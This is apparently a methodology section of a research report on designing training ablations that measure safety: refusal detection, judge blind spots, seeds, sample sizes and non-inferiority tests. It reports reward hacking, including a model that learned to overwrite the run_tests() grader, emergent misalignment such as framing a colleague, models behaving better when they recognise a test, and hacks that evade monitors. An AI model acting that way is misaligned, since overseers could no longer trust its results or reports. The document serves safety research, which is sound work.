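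Misalignment needs its own tests, because reward hacking doesn't always lead to it. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on varied coding tasks with exploitable rewards. Hacking spread to new kinds of task, but they did not find egregious misalignment. Besides the evaluations by MacDiarmid and colleagues, researchers could use the methods in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which test whether a model working as a coding assistant sabotages safety research.

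A faithfulness test should compare the model's reasoning with its output, as UK AISI did in its coding experiments. In Thaman's tests, 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, so a monitor that looked only for such rationales would miss the other 28%. The test should also include hacks the model can carry out without written reasoning, since those are easier to conceal.

### How measurements fail

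Researchers often count refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a standard list of phrases with human labels for 200 responses from 32 models. The list missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the model had declined indirectly. A fine-tuned judge found 93% of them.

A refusal detector that often misses indirect wording can create a false result in an ablation. Suppose both arms decline 90% of harmful requests, and the detector catches 95% of refusals in standard wording but 40% of indirect ones. If standard wording makes up 90% of one arm's refusals and 50% of the other's, the measured refusal rates are 81% and 61%. The 20-point gap would reflect only a difference in style, which drift can easily produce.

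Phrase lists work better in some settings. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) found that 63 of 67 flagged responses were real refusals, and the other four were long answers containing a refusal phrase. According to *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), earlier human checks support phrase matching on XSTest, and the safety classifier LlamaGuard-3 usually understated over-refusal in fine-tuned models. For a base model without standard refusal wording, the phrase list gave a lower over-refusal figure than LlamaGuard-3.

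A language-model judge with written rules can handle unclear cases. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts both vague deflections and answers on harmful topics that leave out the usable details as refusals. Judges still need checking. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), the majority vote of three people matched the labels from a panel of judges on all 25 responses labelled as non-refusals, but on only 20 of the 25 labelled as refusals.

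Saturated benchmarks hide smaller losses. Lee and colleagues measured a StrongREJECT score of 0.018 for Llama-3.1-8B before training, close to the best possible score of zero. If training raised the log-odds of complying by 2 on every harmful request, compliance with a plain request that the model almost always declines might rise from 0.09% to 0.67%. A few hundred prompts would barely reveal that change. The same shift could raise compliance with a disguised request from 27% to 73%. Harmful requests that the starting model sometimes complies with are therefore more informative.

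A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Suppose the models in both arms of an ablation misbehave in 10% of the cases they take to be real and never in a test they recognize. If one model recognizes 80% of the tests and the other 30%, their measured rates of misbehavior are 2% and 7%, although they would behave identically in real use. Researchers can count how often a model's reasoning mentions testing, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Replaying real past conversations, as OpenAI does before a release, should give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

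### Judges that share the reward's blind spots

An evaluation can miss the same harm as the reward even if it uses a different judge. Lee and colleagues studied Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Before training any model on its scores, they compared its verdicts with human labels and found that it confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses as safe. Llama-Guard-3, another safety classifier, also missed 15 of those 30. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, it would have missed about three.

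They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO to refuse harmful requests. In one arm, the reward was 1 minus Jev's probability of harm. In another, it was 1 if that probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With this all-or-nothing reward, the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench fell from 0.287 to about 0.165, so the training looked successful. But Jev also confidently passed more responses that a separate judge, Qwen3Guard, rated harmful. Their share of responses to harmful prompts rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. In the main run with the probability reward, that share fell from 1.48% to 0.54%.

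The separate judges were also unreliable. When the classifier WildGuard supplied the reward, missed harm rose significantly in one of two runs according to one judge, but not according to Qwen3Guard. Most of the disputed responses began with a refusal and then gave the requested content, a pattern that a phrase list would also misclassify.

Of the sampled responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, people judged only 13.3% harmful. Stronger language models caught at most one of the ten confidently passed responses that people had labelled harmful. The two annotators often disagreed, and they never both labelled a confidently passed response harmful. Some of the cases that the judges all miss are therefore ones people are unsure about too, and adding another judge won't settle them.

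### A cheap tier and a fuller tier

The tests below are split into two tiers because running every test on every ablation would be wasteful. The lighter tier is meant for all ablations, and the fuller tier adds tests for a component that developers are about to drop from a training recipe.

| Area | Cheap tier | Added in the fuller tier |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Hidden tests or a secure checker; a few easily hackable problems | ImpossibleBench and djinn, with strict and permissive prompts and several levels of difficulty |
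| Drift | KL by type of prompt, averaged over both policies' outputs; entropy; several answers per prompt | Legibility; general capability by task |
| Refusals | HarmBench, XSTest, and SUM with its answerable originals | Disguised requests, OR-Bench-Hard, paired prompts, UMWP and SelfAware |
| Sycophancy and honesty | "Are you sure?" on questions both arms get right | ELEPHANT and SYCON Bench, with and without user profiles; impossible tasks with an option to report them |
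| Misalignment and faithfulness | Reasoning compared with output in detected hacks | Sabotage and other misalignment evaluations; hacks that need no written reasoning |
| Judges | People read a sample from each arm without knowing which arm it came from | Two judges unlike the reward, plus human labels for responses they pass |

The refusal tests in the low-effort tier need about 1,000 answers per arm. Each run by Lee and colleagues generated 76,800 answers in training, so testing the final model would add little more than 1% to that number. Judging the answers and reading the sample take extra work, but the total is still small compared with training two arms.

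For image models, the equivalent lightweight tier would involve generating several images per prompt, scoring them with a metric unlike the reward, and including prompts the model should decline. The text benchmarks do not cover these checks.

If the smaller tier of tests shows a difference, researchers should run the relevant fuller tests even if nobody plans to remove the component. A tie is not enough to justify dropping the component, because small samples can miss moderate losses. Saving the final models and a few earlier checkpoints from both arms lets researchers run the fuller tier later without retraining.

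## Running and reading an ablation that tests safety

Even a broad set of safety tests can mislead if the experiment compares the wrong arms, stops at a convenient checkpoint or trains each arm only once. Suppose researchers want to drop the KL penalty from a maths training run, but suspect that it helps the model keep refusing harmful requests. They could test this as follows.

1. State the suspected role as a prediction that could fail, such as "without the penalty, the model will comply with more harmful requests after maths training".
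2. Choose arms that differ only in the penalty, and include several values of its strength, β.
3. Before training, fix the main outcome, the point at which to compare the arms, and the largest acceptable rise in harm, called the margin.
4. Train every arm with several random seeds, which change such things as the order of the training examples.
5. Compare the arms on ability and harm together, with an interval around each difference.
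6. Restore the penalty in a damaged model and check whether refusals recover.

Fixing the main outcome early matters because a full test suite creates many chances for a false alarm. If removing the penalty has no effect and researchers test ten independent outcomes at the 5% level, they have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows a workable way to fix the outcome early. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varied how much of it was harmful, and chose the main comparison before each experiment. The paper labels analyses added later as "exploratory".

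Kaplan also uses a helpful baseline, comparing models fine-tuned on harmful advice with models fine-tuned on correct advice. Fine-tuning on correct advice alone cut refusals of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points in Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning switched off. Comparing the harmful-advice models with the original models would therefore have overstated the damage done by the harmful advice. An ablation likewise needs to compare two trained arms, with the starting model as an extra reference.

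### A precedent with exploitable tests

The closest precedent is a project that Aria Wong ran in late 2025. It tested adding components to training rather than removing them, but its design would suit an ablation well. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a conference paper from the project, describes a coding environment in which the model can overwrite the tests that grade it.

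Wong trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 steps on LeetCode programming problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but not that a program could define its own version and replace the real one. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. It usually discovered the trick within 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models cheated on about 79% of test problems. Models trained with the loophole closed cheated on almost none.

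The interventions relied on a monitor that flagged cheating. The penalty intervention subtracted reward from flagged answers, and the screening intervention left them out of the update. Wong also tried telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, and dropping that instruction afterwards.

Each arm was scored on how often the model cheated with the loophole open and how many problems it solved with the loophole closed. An intervention succeeded if the model cheated no more than the closed-loophole baseline and solved at least as many problems. With a perfect monitor, the penalty and screening both met the performance standard, and cheating fell to about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening. With less accurate monitors, the penalty prevented more cheating than screening but reduced coding ability more. Cheating rates alone would not have shown that loss,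 and a model that learns nothing can also have a low cheating rate.

Wong trained three runs per arm. A single run would often have been misleading, because most runs either hardly cheated or ended up cheating 40–60% of the time. With a penalty from a monitor that was right 90% of the time, for example, one of the three runs learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate across the three was 15%.

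The significance tests compared arms across problems, using the average of 30 answers per problem, ten from each of the three runs. They therefore account for variation between problems but not between training runs, so a "significant" result could still change with new seeds.

To test the KL penalty in this environment, researchers could train four arms, using every combination of penalty on or off and loophole open or closed. The arms with the loophole closed would show how the penalty affects honest learning. Testing other suspected roles requires other environments, such as the same conference paper's medical chat task, which partly rewards sycophancy, or the biography-writing task in a follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*.

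### Several values of β

An on-off comparison tests one strength of the penalty. If β = 0.001 makes no difference, the penalty may have no safety role, or it may have been too weak to show one. Testing several values, such as 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, helps separate these explanations. Chance is also less likely to produce a consistent trend than a single gap, since four arms would fall in the predicted order by chance only one time in 24.

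Varying β also shows the tradeoffs of protection. In image generation, *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* found that a weaker initial penalty sped up training, while a stronger one typically produced better-looking images. A developer weighing speed against image quality needs results for intermediate values of β.

A component may affect safety only past a threshold. Kaplan's reasoning model showed no detectable drift until harmful answers made up 90% of its training data, so comparing 0% with 75% would have suggested that harmful data had no effect. Intermediate values need repeat runs too. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty to plot reward against KL distance, and it attributes some out-of-order points to training noise.

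### Removing more than one component

Removing components one at a time can miss a safety role that two of them share. Gao and colleagues note that PPO's limit on each update also slows the policy's movement away from its starting point. Removing the KL penalty from a PPO run might look harmless because the update limit still slows that movement.

An invented example shows the danger.

| Arm (invented figures) | Hacking rate |
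|---|---|
| KL penalty and clipping | 5% |
| Clipping only | 6% |
| KL penalty only | 7% |
| Neither | 30% |

The single removals add 1 and 2 points, so the last arm would reach 8% if their effects simply added. The problem appears only when that arm is trained. The combined changes to GPT-4o show that this can matter in a released product.

Researchers should vary two components together when one could compensate for the other's absence, when one changes the other's effective strength (as advantage normalization does to β), or when a new recipe drops both. This adds two arms, and measuring how far the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects takes about twice as many runs per arm as measuring a simple difference of the same size.

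### Where to compare the arms

Arms learn at different speeds, so which arm looks safer can depend on the choice of checkpoint. In every arm of the next invented example, harmful compliance starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point for each unit of KL divergence from the starting model.

| Checkpoint (invented figures) | Maths accuracy | KL from start | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
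| With penalty, step 200 | 60% | 2 | 3% |
| With penalty, step 400 | 70% | 4 | 5% |
| Without penalty, step 100 | 60% | 4 | 5% |
| Without penalty, step 200 | 70% | 6 | 7% |

The arm without the penalty is 4 points more harmful than the arm with it when the two are compared at step 200. The gap shrinks to 2 points when they are compared at 70% accuracy, and disappears when they are compared at a KL divergence of 4. The arm without the penalty looks less safe at equal steps only because it learns faster and has moved further from the starting model by then.

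Comparing the arms at equal steps shows what happens if a developer deletes the penalty and changes nothing else. Comparing them at equal accuracy shows which arm is safer for the same ability, and is usually the fairest basis for choosing a recipe. Comparing them at equal KL shows whether the penalty changes the kind of drift or only its amount. Even if the arms tie at equal KL, removing the penalty may be unsafe, because the penalty may protect refusals by limiting the amount of drift.

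Two training runs that move a model equally far from its starting point can also do different amounts of damage. In *RL's Razor*, a curve fitted to KL divergence and forgetting explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy problem and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two, so a straight line would explain about 27%.

When models can exploit the tests, researchers should match arms on honest performance rather than training reward, because a model that solves the problems and one that cheats can earn the same reward. They should also save checkpoints often and choose among them without looking at the safety scores.

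A more thorough approach compares models across many training settings instead of at one point. *RL's Razor* trained dozens of models with different settings, plotted accuracy on the new task against performance on old ones, and compared the best trade-offs each training method achieved. The same plot with harmful compliance on one axis would show whether removing a component makes it harder to train a model that is both safe and capable.

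### How many prompts

Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests with the penalty and 5% without it, and each arm answers 313 requests. That is only about 6 harmful answers against 16. The standard error of the difference is

SE = √( (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 313 ) = 0.0146

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the difference is 3 ± 2.9 points and barely excludes zero. If those are the true rates, an experiment of this size has a power of about 53%, meaning that it would miss the difference almost half the time. For the conventional 80% power, each arm needs

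n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.03² ≈ 585 requests

Many safety tests are smaller than this. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could not reliably detect changes smaller than 11 to 23 points. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), a refusal rate of 50% on ten prompts had an interval from 24% to 76%. Small changes in rare behaviour are even harder to detect. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies per model.

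Giving both arms the same requests allows a paired test, which needs fewer of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the difference on each question before averaging. Some requests are hard for any model to handle safely, and pairing removes that shared variation. Suppose the 2% and 5% break down like this:

| | Safe without penalty | Harmful without penalty |
|---|---|---|
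| Safe with penalty | 94.5% | 3.5% |
| Harmful with penalty | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Only the 4% of requests where the arms disagree carry information about the difference. The variance per request falls from 0.067 to 0.035 + 0.005 − 0.03² = 0.039. About 340 requests now give 80% power, and the original 313 give 77%.

Pairing helps more when the arms are more similar. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained copies of the same base models with different seeds in post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse. After correction for sampling noise, the copies' non-refusal rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.984. Two arms with different training methods would probably agree less, but starting both from the same model should preserve much of the benefit of pairing.

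Sampling several answers to each request also helps. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. More answers would add little, because the remaining noise comes from the choice of questions.

The analysis should treat each group of related prompts as a unit, because six rewordings of one request are not six independent requests. In Kaplan's data, such paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. *evalci* (2026) provides a software library for paired and grouped comparisons.

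An easy check is to test the same model twice. The true difference is zero, so the measured differences show how much noise the test produces. Kaplan did this for 40 arms on questions about self-interest, and the interval wrongly excluded zero for two of them, as expected at the 5% level.

### Why more prompts do not replace more seeds

Extra prompts measure one trained model more precisely, but a component's effect is an average over all the models that the training method could produce. Suppose that repeat runs of one arm differ in their true rate of harmful compliance by a standard deviation of 2 points. If each run answers its own sample of n requests and there are S runs per arm, the standard error is

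SE = √( (2 × 0.02² + 0.067/n) / S )

| Runs per arm | Requests per run | Requests per arm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 313 | ± 6.2 points |
| 1 | 3,130 | 3,130 | ± 5.6 points |
| 5 | 313 | 1,565 | ± 2.8 points |

Using ten times as many requests barely narrows the interval, while using five runs cuts its width by more than half. The intervals in the table apply when the researchers already know the spread between runs. If they have to estimate it from five runs, the interval is somewhat wider.

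Safety scores often vary this much or more. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated supervised fine-tuning with five seeds. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of 440 unsafe requests across the seeds. Randomness in the answers explains some of that range, but probably not all of it. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, one Olmo-7B run framed a colleague in 65% of tests and another, with a different seed, did so in 39%, a gap larger than many of the effects an ablation is meant to detect.

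Other measures vary less between seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on code with three seeds and found a standard deviation in accuracy of under 0.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7–1.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The arms also kept the same order. But one measure can be stable while another varies. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three seeds of a 35-billion-parameter fine-tune all reasoned in Greek as intended, yet their accuracy varied by 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe. *What Broke & Why* accepts a single seed for claims such as a speed-up, which repeated measurements can confirm, but not for a two-point gain in accuracy.

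Another difficulty is that some runs may learn to cheat while others don't, so a small number of runs can miss the effect. Suppose that removing a component causes cheating in a third of runs. There is then a 30% chance that none of three runs cheats, and it takes eight runs to bring that chance below 5%. Even if all three runs cheat without the component and none of three cheat with it, an exact two-sided test gives p = 0.10. With four runs per arm, the same all-or-none split gives p = 0.03.

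Running an ablation with more post-training seeds still tests only one base model. Chang and colleagues studied 150 models from 25 sets of pretraining data. The post-training seed accounted for 19% of the variation in how often jailbreaks succeeded, and the pretraining run accounted for 32%. The best jailbreak template for one model was also the best for a model with a different pretraining seed in only 27% of pairs. An important result is therefore worth repeating on a second base model, preferably with attacks that researchers did not select on the first.

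### Showing that removal is safe enough

A non-significant difference does not show that two arms are equally safe. If 6 of 313 answers are harmful with the penalty and 12 of 313 without it, the 95% confidence interval for the increase without the penalty runs from −0.7 to +4.5 points. The result is not significant but is compatible with more than tripling the rate. In Cho and colleagues' pooled result, the limit on possible harm likewise comes from the confidence interval, not the high p-value.

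A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that removal raises harm by at least the margin. Researchers reject this assumption only if the data rule out a rise that large. They add 1.645 standard errors to the difference to get a one-sided 95% upper limit, then check whether that limit is below the margin. The table applies a margin of 2 points to invented results.

| Harmful answers: with / without penalty | Difference | 95% interval | Upper limit | Conclusion |
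|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 12 of 313 | +1.9 | −0.7 to +4.5 | 4.1 | Inconclusive |
| 20 / 25 of 1,000 | +0.5 | −0.8 to +1.8 | 1.6 | Safe enough |
| 20 / 50 of 1,000 | +3.0 | +1.4 to +4.6 | 4.3 | Harmful |
| 100 / 140 of 5,000 | +0.8 | +0.2 to +1.4 | 1.3 | Slightly harmful, within the margin |

If the true rate is 2% in both arms, each arm needs about 610 requests for an 80% chance of passing this test. Halving the margin from 2 points to 1 raises that to about 2,400. Researchers have to set the margin before collecting data, because it determines how many requests they need and because picking it after seeing the data would let them make almost any result pass.

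The calculations in the table apply to one pair of trained models. To judge the training method, researchers should treat each run as one observation. Suppose five runs with the penalty have harmful rates of 1.6%, 2.4%, 1.9%, 2.2% and 1.9%, and five without it have 2.1%, 3.4%, 1.8%, 2.9% and 2.3%. The averages are 2.0% and 2.5%. Allowing for the small number of runs, the upper limit on the increase is about 1.1 points, so removing the penalty passes if the margin is 2 points.

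A pass also applies only to the conditions tested. With reasoning on, Kaplan's Qwen model trained on 75% harmful advice declined extra power or resources at a rate within 3 points of the model trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, its rate was 30 points lower. Researchers should therefore test models with adjustable reasoning in both modes.

### Restoring the component

If removing a component appears harmful, researchers can further check the cause by restoring it. For a penalty, they can continue training a damaged checkpoint in two branches, one with the penalty and one without. The branch without it is necessary because damage sometimes disappears by itself, as the stripes in one Flow-GRPO run did within five rounds. The penalty must pull toward the original model, because using the damaged checkpoint as the reference would help preserve the damage.

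Accuracy on the training task also matters, because a strong penalty for moving away from the original model can restore refusals by undoing the training. If maths accuracy falls back to its starting level as refusals return, the result is little evidence of whether the penalty can protect refusals while the model learns.

Failure to recover doesn't rule out a safety role for the component either, because a component may prevent a loss that it can't repair. As the abstention experiments showed, the usual KL penalty does little to restore a behaviour that the policy no longer produces. Training new runs from the original model, with the penalty in place from the first step, tests directly whether it prevents the loss.

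### Is this too expensive?

Small versions of these experiments are affordable. Manifund's *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions* lists $7,909 in costs for Wong's project, $7,025 for renting processors and $884 for the language-model judge. That paid for more than a dozen arms but excludes the researcher's time. Runs that needed an extra processor for monitoring cost about $60 each. At that price, with five seeds per arm, two arms would cost $600 and all four combinations of two components would cost $1,200.

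One user of the code reports on the same page that the result replicates. Another saw almost no cheating in a run without any intervention, and it is unclear whether the setup or chance was the cause. Anyone reusing the environment should first confirm that the model learns to cheat without an intervention.

The objection is stronger for the largest models, which developers are unlikely to train five times per arm. A reasonable compromise is to run several seeds on a small model, estimate the spread between runs, and then train one pair at full size. A full-size difference well beyond that spread deserves attention, but a smaller one is inconclusive. Because the spread may change with model size, as it did for code accuracy, this method provides weaker evidence than repeated runs of the large model.

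A team that already trains both arms to compare reward has done most of the work needed to compare safety. It needs extra seeds only where the decision depends on a small difference. If it plans to add seeds only when the first result is unclear, it should define "unclear" and set the number of extra seeds in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes false conclusions more likely.
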